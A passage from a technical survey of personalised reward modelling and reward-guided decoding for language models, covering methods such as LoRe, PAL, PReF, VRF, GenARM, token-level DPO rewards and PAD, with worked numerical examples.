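$$|L_D - L_S| \le \frac{1}{3m}\left[g + \sqrt{g^2 + 18\,g\,m\left(\frac{V_{\text{within}}}{n} + V_{\text{between}}\right)}\right], \qquad g = \ln\frac{2}{\delta}.$$

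$V_{\text{within}}$ is how much the loss varies across one person's comparisons, averaged over people, and $V_{\text{between}}$ is how much the average loss varies from person to person. Collecting more comparisons per person reduces only the contribution of $V_{\text{within}}$ to the bound. The table shows the bound for $\delta = 0.05$, with invented values of 0.05 for $V_{\text{within}}$ and 0.01 for $V_{\text{between}}$.

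| Raters | Comparisons from each | Bound on the error |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 0.043 |
| 100 | unlimited | 0.042 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.012 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.007 |

With 100 raters, going from 100 comparisons each to an unlimited number hardly changes the bound. Spreading the same 10,000 comparisons over 1,000 raters cuts the bound by almost three quarters. As $m$ grows, the bound falls to zero at a rate of $1/\sqrt{m}$ for any $n$.

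By the formula alone, one comparison per person is best, but a factorised reward needs more because a single choice reveals almost nothing about a rater's weights. Barreto and colleagues apply their analysis to new users by treating the fitting of $w$ as part of the model, which requires further comparisons from each person. The formula covers only a model fixed in advance. For a model chosen by training, they prove a looser bound that grows with the logarithm of the number of meaningfully different models the training could have chosen.

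Both bounds hold for any model that distinguishes between users, so they are not a reason to prefer the factorised reward over other such designs. The analysis also gives a reason not to personalise when people agree, because a model that can tell users apart needs more data to learn the same thing.

### Blends of shared rewards and prototypes

LoRe requires each user's weights to be non-negative and sum to 1, so each feature acts as a complete reward function and each user's reward is a blend of them, perhaps 70% one and 30% another. This keeps the weights from growing without limit, even when a user has made very few choices. But because no weight can be negative, a population that disagrees about length needs one shared reward that favours short answers and another that favours long ones. The restriction also doesn't fully determine the shared rewards. If no user sits at an extreme, training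 could move the rewards closer together and spread the users' weights further apart without changing any score.

With the worked example's features, LoRe's rule would give weights of about 0.70 and 0.30 and get the third choice narrowly wrong, although other blends rank all four pairs correctly. This happens because the fit maximises the probability of the choices rather than the number of pairs ranked correctly. In practice, LoRe learns its rewards under this restriction, so their scale and direction can adjust to it. It also averages each training user's loss over their own comparisons, which stops the most active raters from dominating the shared rewards.

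A fixed set of rewards is also convenient for generation. Bose and colleagues cite earlier work in which developers tune one language model for each shared reward and combine the models according to $w$, instead of tuning one for each user.

Chen, Rege and colleagues (2024), in *PAL*, a different team from the one behind PAD, start from an older model of choice by the psychologist Clyde Coombs. Each person has an ideal point in a space of possible responses and prefers whichever response is closer to it. If $z_1$ and $z_2$ are the positions of two responses and $a_u$ is the user's ideal point, the difference in squared distance is

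$$\lVert z_2-a_u\rVert^2-\lVert z_1-a_u\rVert^2 = 2\,a_u\cdot(z_1-z_2)+\lVert z_2\rVert^2-\lVert z_1\rVert^2.$$

When this is positive, the user prefers the first response. The first term on the right is a factorised reward with $a_u$ as the weights, and the rest is the same for everyone. The distance rule can easily represent a preference for a moderate amount of something. One person may want about 50 words and another about 300, and each would find a much shorter or longer response worse. A weight on length alone can't express this, because it always favours either the shortest or the longest response.

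To avoid learning a separate ideal point from each person's few choices, PAL places every user somewhere between $K$ prototypes:

$$a_u = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_{u,k}\,p_k, \qquad w_{u,k}\ge 0,\quad \sum_k w_{u,k}=1.$$

A prototype is the ideal point of a typical group. A user with all their weight on one prototype is a pure member of that group, but most users lie between groups. For a user who hasn't made any choices yet, PAL can start with the average of the known users.

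In the first version of PAL, the ideal point also passes through a neural network before the distance is computed. This makes the reward nonlinear in the weights, and fitting them can get stuck in a poor solution. The second version makes each prototype a function of the prompt and scores responses with an inner product, which Bose and colleagues identify as a special case of the factorised reward. Prompt-dependent prototypes make sense because, as Xie and colleagues note, people can share preferences for one purpose but not for others. Users of a therapy chatbot may want much the same from it and still disagree about recipes. However, each user's weights stay the same across prompts, so the model can represent someone who wants brevity at work and detail at home only if the prototypes already make that distinction.

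### Choosing which questions to ask

PReF tries to learn more from each answer. After every choice, it updates the weights and looks for the pair of responses whose reward gap is most uncertain. It measures the uncertainty by

$$U(\Delta)=\sqrt{\Delta^{\top}H^{-1}\Delta}, \qquad H=\beta I+\sum_j \sigma'(w\cdot\Delta_j)\,\Delta_j\Delta_j^{\top}.$$

The matrix $H$ records which differences between responses the user's answers have covered. Each answer adds information about differences similar to its own $\Delta_j$, and adds most when the model predicted that the user was about equally likely to choose either response. $U$ is large for differences that earlier questions barely tested. PReF can also generate a new pair of responses for the user to compare, by steering a language model towards one response at each end of the most uncertain direction.

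In the worked example, three of the four comparisons traded brevity against warmth. For two pairs that differ by the same amount overall, the reward gap is about 1.5 times as uncertain when one response is both shorter and warmer as when the two qualities trade off. PReF would therefore ask the user next to compare a short, warm answer with a long, cold one, which tests how strongly the user cares about the two qualities together. All the weights that fit the earlier choices predict the same winner, but $U$ is still high because it measures uncertainty about the size of the reward gap.

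With 15 questions chosen by this rule, PReF reached an accuracy that took more than 40 random questions to match. Most of its tests used language models in place of users. Real people may need more questions, because they can get bored or change their minds.

### Inferring the weights with an encoder

Fitting weights separately for each user makes no use of what the system has already learned about how people's choices correlate. Variational preference learning (VPL), which Poddar and colleagues introduced in 2024, instead trains a network to infer each user's vector. As Bose and colleagues describe it, an encoder reads the user's past comparisons and outputs a vector, and a second network computes the reward from that vector and the response. Adding noise to the vector during training helps the second network give sensible rewards throughout the vector space, even for vectors that match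 no training user. Inferring a new user's vector then takes only one pass through the encoder. Unlike the factorised reward, the second network's reward doesn't have to be linear in the vector, so negating the vector doesn't necessarily reverse the rankings.

The encoder makes VPL fast, but VPL's results then depend on the encoder. Bose and colleagues found that giving VPL more of a user's choices changed its vectors little, whereas a direct fit kept improving. VPL can also undergo posterior collapse, where the encoder gives nearly the same output for everyone and the reward stops depending on the user. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) links this collapse to the small amount of feedback per user and to the way VPL infers each user in isolation.

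Their method, VRF, keeps the encoder but goes back to the factorised reward. For each past comparison, the encoder gives an estimate of the user's position in a preference space, as a mean $\mu_i$ with a variance $\sigma_i^2$. VRF combines the estimates so that the more certain ones count for more:

$$\mu_u=\frac{\sum_i \mu_i/\sigma_i^2}{\sum_i 1/\sigma_i^2}, \qquad \sigma_u^2=\frac{1}{\sum_i 1/\sigma_i^2}.$$

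In one dimension, an estimate of 2 with variance 1 and an estimate of 0 with variance 4 combine to 1.6 with variance 0.8. VRF also learns a mean and variance in the same space for each shared reward. It measures the distance between the user and each shared reward, counting differences in both mean and variance, and converts the distances into weights that sum to 1. The closest reward gets the largest weight.

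Lee and colleagues want the uncertainty to reflect varied tastes as well as scarce data, but the combined variance captures only part of this. If one user's choices give estimates of 2 and 2, and another's give 2 and −2, each with variance 1, the combined variance is 0.5 for both users, even though the second user's choices conflict. The conflict shows up only in the weights, which spread out because the second user's mean is 0 and may be about equally far from several shared rewards.

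VRF's training loss takes account of that spread. If $\mu_\Delta$ is the weighted average of the gaps under the shared rewards and $\sigma_\Delta^2$ is their weighted variance, the predicted chance of choosing the first response is

$$\sigma\!\left(\frac{\mu_\Delta}{\sqrt{1+\pi\sigma_\Delta^2/8}}\right).$$

Suppose a user weights two shared rewards equally, and the gaps between two responses on those rewards are 3 and −1. The average gap is 1, which would normally mean a 73% chance that the user prefers the first response, but VRF lowers this to 65% because the variance of the gaps is 4. The correction never changes the sign of the average gap. It affects how much the model learns from each comparison during training. Once the weights are set, VRF ranks responses by the plain weighted sum of the rewards.

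### Starting from a typical user

The penalty in the worked example pulls a user's weights towards zero, and weights of zero represent someone who is indifferent to everything. Since people's tastes overlap, it is better to pull the weights towards those of a typical user when the user has made few choices.

MRM (meta reward modeling), the method in *One Adapts to Any*, learns such a default, a set of starting weights $w_0$. It uses MAML, a general technique for training models that adapt quickly. In each round, it splits the choices of each training user into two sets. Starting from $w_0$, it takes one or a few small steps that make the choices in the first set more probable:

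$$w_u = w_0-\alpha\,\nabla_w L_u(w_0).$$

Then it tests the adjusted weights on the second set and uses the errors to improve both $w_0$ and the shared rewards. This favours starting weights that work well after a little adaptation, even if they aren't the best for the average person.

A new user goes through only the first part. If $w_0$ were $(0.5,\ 0.5)$ and $\alpha$ were 0.2, a single step on the four comparisons above would give $(0.73,\ 0.53)$, which ranks all four pairs correctly. Taking few steps also keeps the weights near $w_0$, as a penalty would. But a user with unusual tastes needs more steps, or more choices, to move far enough from $w_0$.

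MRM gives more influence in training to users whose second set it predicts badly, so that the majority doesn't determine everything. These users may have unusual tastes, but they may also have chosen carelessly, and it's impossible to tell which from the size of the loss.

### Updating the model on the user's own history

P-TTT, the remedy that Wang and colleagues proposed for ignored labels, is a form of test-time training, in which a model's parameters change while it is in use. Its personal part is a whole matrix inside the reward model instead of a short vector, yet it works much like a factorised reward. Let $k$ be the network's internal activations at the end of a response, just before this matrix, with $k_i^{+}$ for the chosen and $k_i^{-}$ for the rejected response in past choice $i$. The user's matrix is then

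$$W_u = W_0+\eta\, v\sum_i (k_i^{+}-k_i^{-})^{\top}.$$

Here $v$ is a direction derived from the layer that outputs the reward, and $\eta$ sets the size of the change. When the model scores a new response with activations $k$, the personal part of the matrix's output is

$$\eta\, v\,\Big[\sum_i (k_i^{+}-k_i^{-})\cdot k\Big].$$

The expression in brackets is a factorised reward. Its features are the activations, and its weights are the sum of the differences between the user's chosen and rejected responses. A single step of logistic regression, starting from zero weights, gives the same sum up to a constant. The match is approximate in the full model because later layers transform the output before it reaches the score.

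The update takes one pass through the model, which can then score new responses without the past choices in its prompt. However, the sum may not fit the choices it came from. In the worked example, the differences add up to $(3,\ 1)$, which makes brevity three times as important as warmth and gets the third choice wrong, while logistic regression finds weights that fit all four. P-TTT can partly make up for this because it trains the rest of the reward model with the update in place, so the network can learn activations for which a simple sum works well.

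## From scores for whole responses to rewards for single tokens

Reward-guided decoding needs a reward for each token, but people compare only finished responses. For a user who likes short answers, the system may have to choose between ending a sentence with a full stop and continuing it with a comma, and no one has labelled which token is better.

### Generation as a series of decisions

*From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) describes text generation as a decision process, the standard set-up in reinforcement learning. The state $s_t$ is the prompt plus all the tokens written so far, and the action $a_t$ is the next token. Transitions are deterministic, because the next state $s_{t+1}$ is always $s_t$ with $a_t$ added at the end. The language model is the policy $\pi(a \mid s)$, which gives the probability of each token in each state. The process stops when the model produces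 an end-of-text token.

Each step carries a reward $r(s_t,a_t)$, and these rewards add up to the score for the response. An ordinary reward model fits this scheme if every token earns 0 except the last, which earns the whole score. But that gives no help with the earlier tokens, so the system also needs to know what each token is likely to lead to. Two functions express this:

$$Q^\pi(s_t,a_t)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{i\ge t} r(s_i,a_i)\Big], \qquad V^\pi(s)=\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\,Q^\pi(s,a).$$

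$Q$ is the expected total reward after adding token $a$ in state $s$ and letting the policy write the rest. $V$ is the expected total reward from state $s$ before the policy chooses the next token. $Q-V$ is the token's advantage, how much better it is than the policy's average choice.

Suppose the answer so far is "A mortgage is a loan for buying a house", and the user likes brevity. Answers that continue with a full stop get an average reward of 1.5, and answers that continue with a comma get 0.5. If the base model generates the full stop 30% of the time and the comma 70%, the average reward is $V = 0.3 \times 1.5 + 0.7 \times 0.5 = 0.8$. The full stop therefore has an advantage of $1.5 - 0.8 = 0.7$, and the comma has an advantage of $0.5 - 0.8 = -0.3$. A system with these numbers could easily steer the text, but it has to estimate them using a reward model trained only on finished answers.

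### Scoring unfinished text

The simplest solution is to score the fragment as if it were a finished response. Khanov, Burapacheep and Li (2024), in *ARGS*, take the $k$ most likely next tokens, add each one to the text and score the result with an ordinary reward model. They then choose the token $v$ with the highest value of

$$\log \pi_{\text{base}}(v\mid s) + w\, r(s,v),$$

or sample among the candidates according to these values. The weight $w$ sets how strongly the reward counts. With $w = 1.5$, their setting for a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, the full stop in the mortgage answer would beat the comma if its fragment scored about 0.56 higher.

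This takes $k$ runs of the reward model for every token, which is practical if the reward model is small. In *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation*, Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024) estimate that with ten candidates and a reward model a twentieth of the base model's size, the extra computation is about half of what the base model uses. Best-of-10 adds nine times the base model's computation. ARGS is still a common baseline, for example in *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (2026).

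Rashid and colleagues proved that a reward model trained only on whole responses can give partial responses any score without changing its training loss, because the loss is computed only on whole responses. In the extreme case, every partial response scores 0, and the guided text is the same as the base model's own text until the last token.

The theorem shows only what can happen, so Rashid and colleagues tested how often it does. They took 40 pairs of summaries, truncated three quarters of the pairs, and had two people pick the more promising summary in each pair. The scores from a reward model trained on whole summaries matched these choices on 80% of the uncut pairs, but on only 50%, 43% and 50% of pairs cut to a quarter, half and three quarters of their length. There were only about ten pairs at each length, fewer after the researchers removed ties, and people may also be poor judges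 of partial summaries.

Fragment scores carry some information in practice. In the same paper's summarisation test, ARGS reached an average reward of 1.57, as scored by a separate reward model, compared with −0.11 for ordinary sampling from the same base model. The network has presumably learned something from whole summaries that also applies to partial ones. But in Khanov and colleagues' experiments, raising $w$ first increased the average reward and then lowered it, even though the same reward model did both the steering and the final scoring. They suspect that a high weight favours tokens that look good immediately at the expense of the full response.

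Choosing tokens greedily is safe only under some assumption about how early choices affect the final result. *Tokenized Bandit for LLM Decoding and Alignment* (Shin, Yang and colleagues, 2025) showed that without such an assumption, the difficulty of learning which tokens to choose from feedback on finished text grows exponentially with length. Greedy choice is nearly optimal under the paper's proposed assumption that adding the same token to two texts of equal length never widens the gap in their value. This is plausible for much ordinary prose, but exceptions are easy to find. For example, "These mushrooms are always" and "These mushrooms are never" are about equally useful, but adding "safe" to both widens the gap in their value.

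To fix this, Rashid and colleagues also train the reward model on fragments of responses. They cut the chosen and rejected responses at the same length, keep the original label and apply the Bradley-Terry loss. With enough data, the difference between two fragments' scores then gives the probability that a response starting with the first beats a response starting with the second. If the fragments are identical, the difference is 0, as it should be. On summaries, this training raised the average reward from 1.57 to 2.06 with greedy selection and to 2.36 with sampling. On dialogue, the gain over ARGS was too small to distinguish from noise.

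The fragment scores now forecast how the writers of the training data would have continued, but the base model may continue differently. This method also doesn't reproduce what RLHF would do with the whole-response reward. Rashid and colleagues showed that each fragment length has its own ideal distribution, and that these distributions don't form a single policy. Computing the exact next-token probabilities would require summing over every possible continuation, which is impossible for text of any useful length.

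### Forecasting the finished response

Another solution is to finish the response before scoring it. For every candidate token, the base model writes the rest of the answer, the reward model scores the result, and the system keeps the token that led to the best score. Xu, Sehwag and colleagues (2024), in *GenARM*, cite Transfer Q as an example and object to how much computation it requires. With ten candidates per token and a response of 200 tokens, the base model would write about 199,000 tokens to produce those 200. Scoring only one completion per candidate also gives a noisy estimate, because the base model might have continued in many other ways.

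Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, move that work into training by teaching a separate network to estimate $V$, the average final reward if the base model continues from a given fragment. In one version, the base model writes many responses, the reward model scores them, and the network learns to predict each final score from every fragment of the response. The same fragment can lead to different final scores, so a network trained to minimise squared error learns to predict their average.

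Their other version doesn't need new responses from the base model. It relies on the fact that the value of an unfinished text must equal the average value after one more token:

$$V(s)=\sum_a \pi_{\text{base}}(a\mid s)\,V(s,a),$$

where $(s,a)$ is the text with $a$ added. For a finished text, $V$ is simply the reward. Training pushes the network's estimates to satisfy these equations, so information about the final score spreads backwards from the end of the response to earlier fragments.

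To generate text, Controlled Decoding multiplies the base model's probability for each token by $e^{\lambda V(s,a)}$, where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the steering. In the mortgage example with $\lambda = 1$, the full stop's probability would rise from 30% to 54%. The value network can also choose between blocks of tokens. The base model writes several candidates for the next block, and the system keeps the one with the highest $V$ before moving on. Mudgal and colleagues report that this method reaches the same reward as best-of-N with up to ten times fewer samples.

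However, $V$ depends on the base model whose continuations it predicts. Rashid and colleagues argue that developers would therefore have to retrain it for every new base model, although Mudgal and colleagues found that their $V$ also helped a base model it had not been trained for. $V$ also predicts how the base model would finish the response without steering, but the system will steer every later token.

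### Token probabilities as rewards

Xu and colleagues avoid the separate value network by building the reward model so that its score is a sum over tokens from the start. GenARM's reward model is itself a language model, $\pi_r$, and the reward for a response is its log-probability:

$$r(x,y)=\sum_t \log \pi_r(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}),$$

where $y_{<t}$ is the response before token $t$. The training data and the loss are the usual ones, except that a constant $\beta_r$ multiplies the reward. During generation, the next token has probability proportional to

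$$\pi_{\text{base}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\;\pi_r(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})^{1/\beta}.$$

Running each model once scores every token in the vocabulary, whereas ARGS has to run the reward model once for each candidate. *PARM* (Lin, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) and *UniARM* (2026) keep this definition of the reward.

Requiring the reward to be a log-probability doesn't restrict how it can compare whole responses to a prompt. Giving each response a probability proportional to $e^{r}$ turns any reward $r$ into a probability distribution. The logarithm of that probability is $r$ minus a constant for the prompt, and the constant cancels in every comparison. Xu and colleagues conclude that their reward model can steer a base model towards any distribution of responses that an ordinary reward model could.

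This result applies to whole responses, and sampling token by token doesn't always produce the same distribution. Suppose the base model and $\pi_r$ both give 50% to each of two opening words, A and B. After B, both give 90% to one word and 10% to another. After A, the base model gives the two possible next words 10% and 90%, while $\pi_r$ gives them 90% and 10%. With $\beta = 1$, the formula for whole responses gives A a probability of 18%. Sampling one token at a time gives A 50%, because the probabilities for the first word don't reflect how the two models differ after A.

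A log-probability also mixes how much people like a token with how predictable it is. If $\pi_r$ resembles an ordinary language model, a predictable word such as "the" gets a reward near 0, while a rare word gets a large negative one even if it suits the user. The implicit reward removes much of this effect by dividing by the probabilities of a second model that has not learned the preference.

### The reward implied by a tuned language model

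Direct preference optimization, or DPO, tunes a language model on recorded choices without training a separate reward model. The original derivation treated the whole response as one decision, but Rafailov and colleagues showed that DPO can also be derived token by token. They start from the RLHF problem, which penalizes the model for drifting from the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The log-probability of a response is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so the penalty is also a sum, with a term $\beta\log(\pi(a\mid s)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s))$ for each token.

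Write $V^*(s)$ for the best expected total from state $s$, with future penalties subtracted, and

$$Q^*(s,a)=r(s,a)+V^*(s,a),$$

where $V^*$ is 0 once the text is finished. (Rafailov and colleagues also include $\beta\log\pi_{\text{ref}}$ in $Q^*$, so their formulas look slightly different.) The derivation then goes as follows:

1. In each state, the best policy maximises the average of $Q^*(s,a)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)}$ over the tokens it might choose. The solution is to multiply each reference probability by $e^{Q^*/\beta}$ and rescale, so that $\pi^*(a\mid s)=\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)\,e^{Q^*(s,a)/\beta}/Z(s)$.

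2. The constant $Z(s)=\sum_a\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)\,e^{Q^*(s,a)/\beta}$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Putting the solution back into the average gives its maximum value, $V^*(s)=\beta\log Z(s)$.

3. Taking the logarithm of the first formula gives

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)}=Q^*(s,a)-V^*(s).$$

4. Replacing $Q^*$ by its definition turns the right-hand side into $r(s,a)+V^*(s,a)-V^*(s)$. When these terms are added up over a response, each intermediate $V^*$ appears once with a plus and once with a minus. What remains is the total reward minus $V^*(s_0)$, the value of the prompt.

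5. Two responses to the same prompt share $V^*(s_0)$, so it cancels in the Bradley-Terry rule. A developer can therefore put the summed log-ratios in place of the reward and train the language model directly on people's choices.

The log-ratio for a token is thus its advantage under the best policy. Suppose $Q^*$ is 1.5 for the full stop in the mortgage answer and 0.5 for the comma, with $\beta = 1$. Then $V^* = \ln(0.3e^{1.5}+0.7e^{0.5}) = 0.92$, and the tuned model generates the full stop 54% of the time instead of 30%. The implicit rewards are $\ln(0.54/0.30)$, or about 0.58, for the full stop and −0.42 for the comma.

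$V^*$ can be higher than the $V$ in Controlled Decoding because it accounts for later steering. Suppose one token leads to an answer with reward 2 in 10% of the base model's continuations and reward 0 in the rest, while another always leads to an answer with reward 0.5. In Controlled Decoding, $V$ is 0.2 after the first token and 0.5 after the second, which favours the second. With $\beta = 0.5$, $V^*$ is also 0.5 after the second token, but it is 0.92 after the first because a steered model can produce the high-reward answer much more than 10% of the time.

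### What the labels leave undetermined

Suppose two reward models both give a three-token response a total reward of 2, but one gives the tokens 0, 0 and 2, and the other gives them 1, 0.5 and 0.5. Comparisons of whole responses use only the total, so both models have the same loss, however many comparisons people make. During generation with $\beta = 1$, however, the first model leaves the odds of the opening token relative to a token with reward 0 unchanged, while the second multiplies them by 2.7.

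All such alternatives follow one pattern. Give every state a number $\Phi(s)$, called a potential, and replace the reward by

$$r'(s_t,a_t)=r(s_t,a_t)+\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t).$$

Adding the change in potential to each token's reward leaves the total reward the same if the potential is 0 at the start and the end. For example, suppose three tokens have rewards of 0, 0 and 2, and the potential is 0 before the first token and then 1, 1.5 and 0 after each token in turn. The rewards become $0+1-0=1$, $0+1.5-1=0.5$ and $2+0-1.5=0.5$, which still add up to 2. Ng and colleagues showed in 1999 that such a change never alters the optimal policy. This holds for a system that plans to the end of the text, but the change will affect a decoder that uses only the next token's reward.

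The log-ratio form uses $V^*$ as the potential. The tuned model's probabilities must add up to 1 in every state, so the average of $e^{\text{reward}/\beta}$ under the reference model must also be 1. This rules out most ways of assigning rewards to tokens. Suppose $\beta = 1$ and the reference model gives the response's three successive tokens probabilities of 20%, 50% and 40%. Rewards of (1, 0.5, 0.5) raise these to 54%, 82% and 66%. Rewards of (0, 0, 2) would raise the last token's probability to 296%, so the log-ratio form can't produce them with this reference model. It could if the last token's reference probability were below about 13.5%.

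The reference model therefore affects which token gets the credit. In the table, the three-token response earns 2 and every other response earns 0, again with $\beta = 1$.

| Reference probability of each token | Implicit reward of each token |
|---|---|
| 50%, 50%, 50% | 0.37, 0.48, 0.57 |
| 50%, 100%, 100% | 0.57, 0, 0 |
| 100%, 100%, 50% | 0, 0, 0.57 |

The totals are below 2 because they omit $V^*(s_0)$, which is the same for all responses to the prompt. The credit goes to the tokens that determined the outcome. A token gets zero reward, however good it is, if the reference model was certain to generate it.

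This way of assigning credit depends on three assumptions. People's choices must follow the Bradley-Terry rule, and the tuned model must have reached the optimum for its reference model and $\beta$. The comparisons must also determine the reward of every possible response, but real data cover almost none of those responses. For a single pair in the training set, raising the probability of one token a lot or of three tokens a little can give the same loss. The resulting models differ only on texts that nobody compared, so which one training produces depends on how the network generalises.

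Rafailov and colleagues offer some encouraging evidence that training on whole responses can produce sensible rewards for single tokens. They tuned a model with 2.8 billion parameters on choices between whole summaries, then took a correct summary of a post about a job offer and changed the salary from 38k to 250k and the position from entry-level to management. The implicit reward dropped at the wrong words and changed little elsewhere. But they illustrate this with only a few examples, and they call for a larger study. They also searched for the most probable summary under the tuned model, which by the derivation is equivalent to searching for a high reward. Keeping five candidates at each step raised the win rate against human-chosen summaries, as judged by GPT-4, by 10 to 15%. With more candidates, the summaries became much longer and the win rate fell.

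If the base model is the reference model itself, multiplying its probabilities by $e^{\text{implicit reward}/\beta}$ gives exactly $\pi^*$ at every token. That achieves nothing new, since $\pi^*$ is just the tuned model. The implicit reward becomes useful when it steers a different base model, often a larger one:

$$\pi(a\mid s)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{base}}(a\mid s)\left(\frac{\pi^*(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)}\right)^{\gamma},$$

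with $\gamma$ for the strength of the steering. If a larger model gave the full stop 20% and the comma 80%, the ratios from the mortgage example would raise the full stop to 40% with $\gamma = 1$. The guarantee of an optimal result no longer holds, because the advantages assume that the small tuned model will write the rest of the answer. Chen and colleagues use this kind of steering in PAD, with a user's preference weights applied to the log-ratio.

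## How one method, PAD, separates the preference from text generation

PAD (Personalized Alignment at Decoding-time) steers a frozen base model with a personalised reward for each token. In the theory behind it, the preference enters only through the weights in that reward. The important difference in the system Chen and colleagues built is that its reward model also reads the preference as text in its prompt.

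### Weights and forecasts

For a preference $p$, the reward for adding token $a$ to the text $s$ is

$$R(p,s,a)=w_p^{\top}\phi(s,a).$$

This is the factorised reward again, applied to a single token instead of a whole response. The $d$ numbers in $\phi(s,a)$ describe what the token contributes, such as how expert or informative it makes the text. The $d$ numbers in $w_p$ are the preference weights, which stay the same throughout the response.

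To choose well, the system needs $Q$, the expected total reward. If a fixed policy $\pi$ writes the rest of the text, this is

$$Q^{\pi}(p,s_t,a_t)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{i\ge t} w_p^{\top}\phi(s_i,a_i)\Big]=w_p^{\top}\,\psi^{\pi}(s_t,a_t), \qquad \psi^{\pi}(s_t,a_t)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{i\ge t}\phi(s_i,a_i)\Big].$$

The weights are the same at every step, so they can be moved outside the average. The remaining factor, $\psi^\pi$, is known in reinforcement learning as the successor features. It is the expected sum of future features when a fixed policy generates the rest of the text.

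Suppose the two features are brevity and warmth, and the mortgage answer can continue with a full stop or a comma. The policy's continuations have average feature totals of $(2.0,\ 0.2)$ after the full stop and $(0.5,\ 1.0)$ after the comma. For a user with weights $(1,\ 0.5)$, the expected rewards are 2.1 for the full stop and 1.0 for the comma, so the full stop is better. For a user with weights $(0.2,\ 1)$, the expected rewards are 0.6 and 1.1, so the comma is better. Forecasting how the text will develop takes the most computation, but all users can share the forecast, so the second user needs no new continuations.

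The separation is exact only while the policy stays fixed, but steering the text towards a user's preference changes the policy. Chen and colleagues still write the optimal $Q^*$ in the same form, and give a theorem that bounds the loss for new weights close to those used in training.

### Log-ratios as features

PAD takes its features for single tokens from the implicit reward, the log-ratio between a tuned language model and its reference model. To bring in the preference, Chen and colleagues assume that

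$$\log\pi(a\mid s,p)=w_p^{\top}\log\hat\pi(a\mid s),$$

where $\log\hat\pi(a\mid s)$ is a list of $d$ numbers for each token. One way to picture this is as $d$ tuned language models, each specialised in one quality, with $w_p$ deciding how much each one counts. The features of a token are then the log-ratios $\log(\hat\pi_\theta/\hat\pi_{\text{ref}})$, where $\theta$ marks the model in training.

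As in DPO, the summed log-ratios replace the reward in the Bradley-Terry rule, so the training loss for one pair is:

$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\,w_p^{\top}\left[\sum_t\log\frac{\hat\pi_\theta(y^w_t\mid s^w_t)}{\hat\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^w_t\mid s^w_t)}-\sum_t\log\frac{\hat\pi_\theta(y^l_t\mid s^l_t)}{\hat\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^l_t\mid s^l_t)}\right]\right).$$

Here $y^w$ is the chosen response and $y^l$ the rejected one. Suppose there is a single feature, $\beta = 1$, and the log-ratios add up to 1.2 for the chosen response and −0.3 for the rejected one. A weight of 1 gives a gap of 1.5 and an 82% chance of the recorded choice. A weight of 0.5 lowers this to 68%, and a negative weight makes the rejected response more likely to be chosen. With one feature and a weight of 1, the formula is the DPO loss.

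The assumption can't hold exactly for every user, because a weighted sum of log-probabilities usually doesn't correspond to probabilities that add up to 1. If a feature gives two tokens 50% each, a weight of 2 turns this into 25% each, which adds up to only 50%. Rescaling fixes this, and the correction is harmless during generation because it is the same for every candidate for the next token. But in training, the chosen and rejected responses pass through different unfinished texts, each with its own correction, so the corrections don't cancel. For weights other than 1, the loss therefore only approximates the one that the DPO derivation would give.

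### Training in two stages

The reward model starts from Llama-3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model from Meta that also serves as the reference model. Chen and colleagues trained the reward model on four datasets in which each example is labelled with the preference it represents.

| Data | Examples | Preference labels |
|---|---|---|
| RiC | 160,000 | Helpful, harmless, humour, and combinations of these |
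| HelpSteer2 | 35,000 | Helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity, verbosity |
| BeaverTails-30k | 30,000 | Harmless |
| UltraFeedback | 240,000 | Instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness |

Chen and colleagues followed the procedure of Rewards-in-Context (RiC), an earlier method for balancing several objectives. They scored existing dialogues for the three qualities and kept pairs whose scores differed by 0.5 to 1.5. For HelpSteer2 and UltraFeedback, they made pairs by comparing the ratings already in the data. The preferred response in a pair can therefore change when the label changes, say from "helpful" to "humour". But the labels name only qualities of text, so PAD's training data don't show what any individual user prefers.

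Each training prompt begins with an instruction to take a preference into account. The preference itself follows in a short sentence, such as a request for an expert and comprehensive response, and then comes the user's question. The reward model learns from these prompts in two stages:

1. Training holds $w_p$ at 1 for every preference and adjusts the main part of the network, called the backbone, to minimise the loss above. The adjustment uses LoRA, a technique that leaves the original parameters alone and trains small matrices added to them.
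2. Training then freezes the backbone and adjusts only an extra linear layer, the head, which outputs $w_p$. This stage can change how much each feature counts but can't add a feature that the backbone failed to learn.

A new user, or someone acting for them, writes a short description of the preference, and the head turns it into weights, so the user doesn't have to compare any responses. PReF and LoRe instead fit the weights to the user's own choices. PAD's approach is more convenient when people can describe what they want, but it never checks the weights against choices the user has made.

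### One decoding step

During generation, PAD takes the base model's ten most probable next tokens and gives each one the score

$$\log\pi_{\text{base}}(a\mid s)+\beta\,w_p^{\top}\log\frac{\hat\pi_\theta(a\mid s)}{\hat\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)}.$$

It adds the token with the highest score to the text and repeats the process. In this formula, $\beta$ sets the strength of the steering, which differs from its role in training. Chen and colleagues used $\beta = 1$ and ten candidates because these settings gave the best average reward on their validation data.

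The table shows the arithmetic for the answer "A mortgage is a loan for buying a house", using three candidate tokens and a single feature that favours brevity. The third column gives the tuned model's probability divided by the reference model's. The last two columns give the steered probabilities for a user who wants brevity (weight +1) and one who wants the opposite (weight −1).

| Next token | Base probability | Ratio | Weight +1 | Weight −1 |
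|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comma | 0.50 | 0.8 | 0.36 | 0.53 |
| Full stop | 0.30 | 2.0 | 0.55 | 0.13 |
| "and" | 0.20 | 0.5 | 0.09 | 0.34 |

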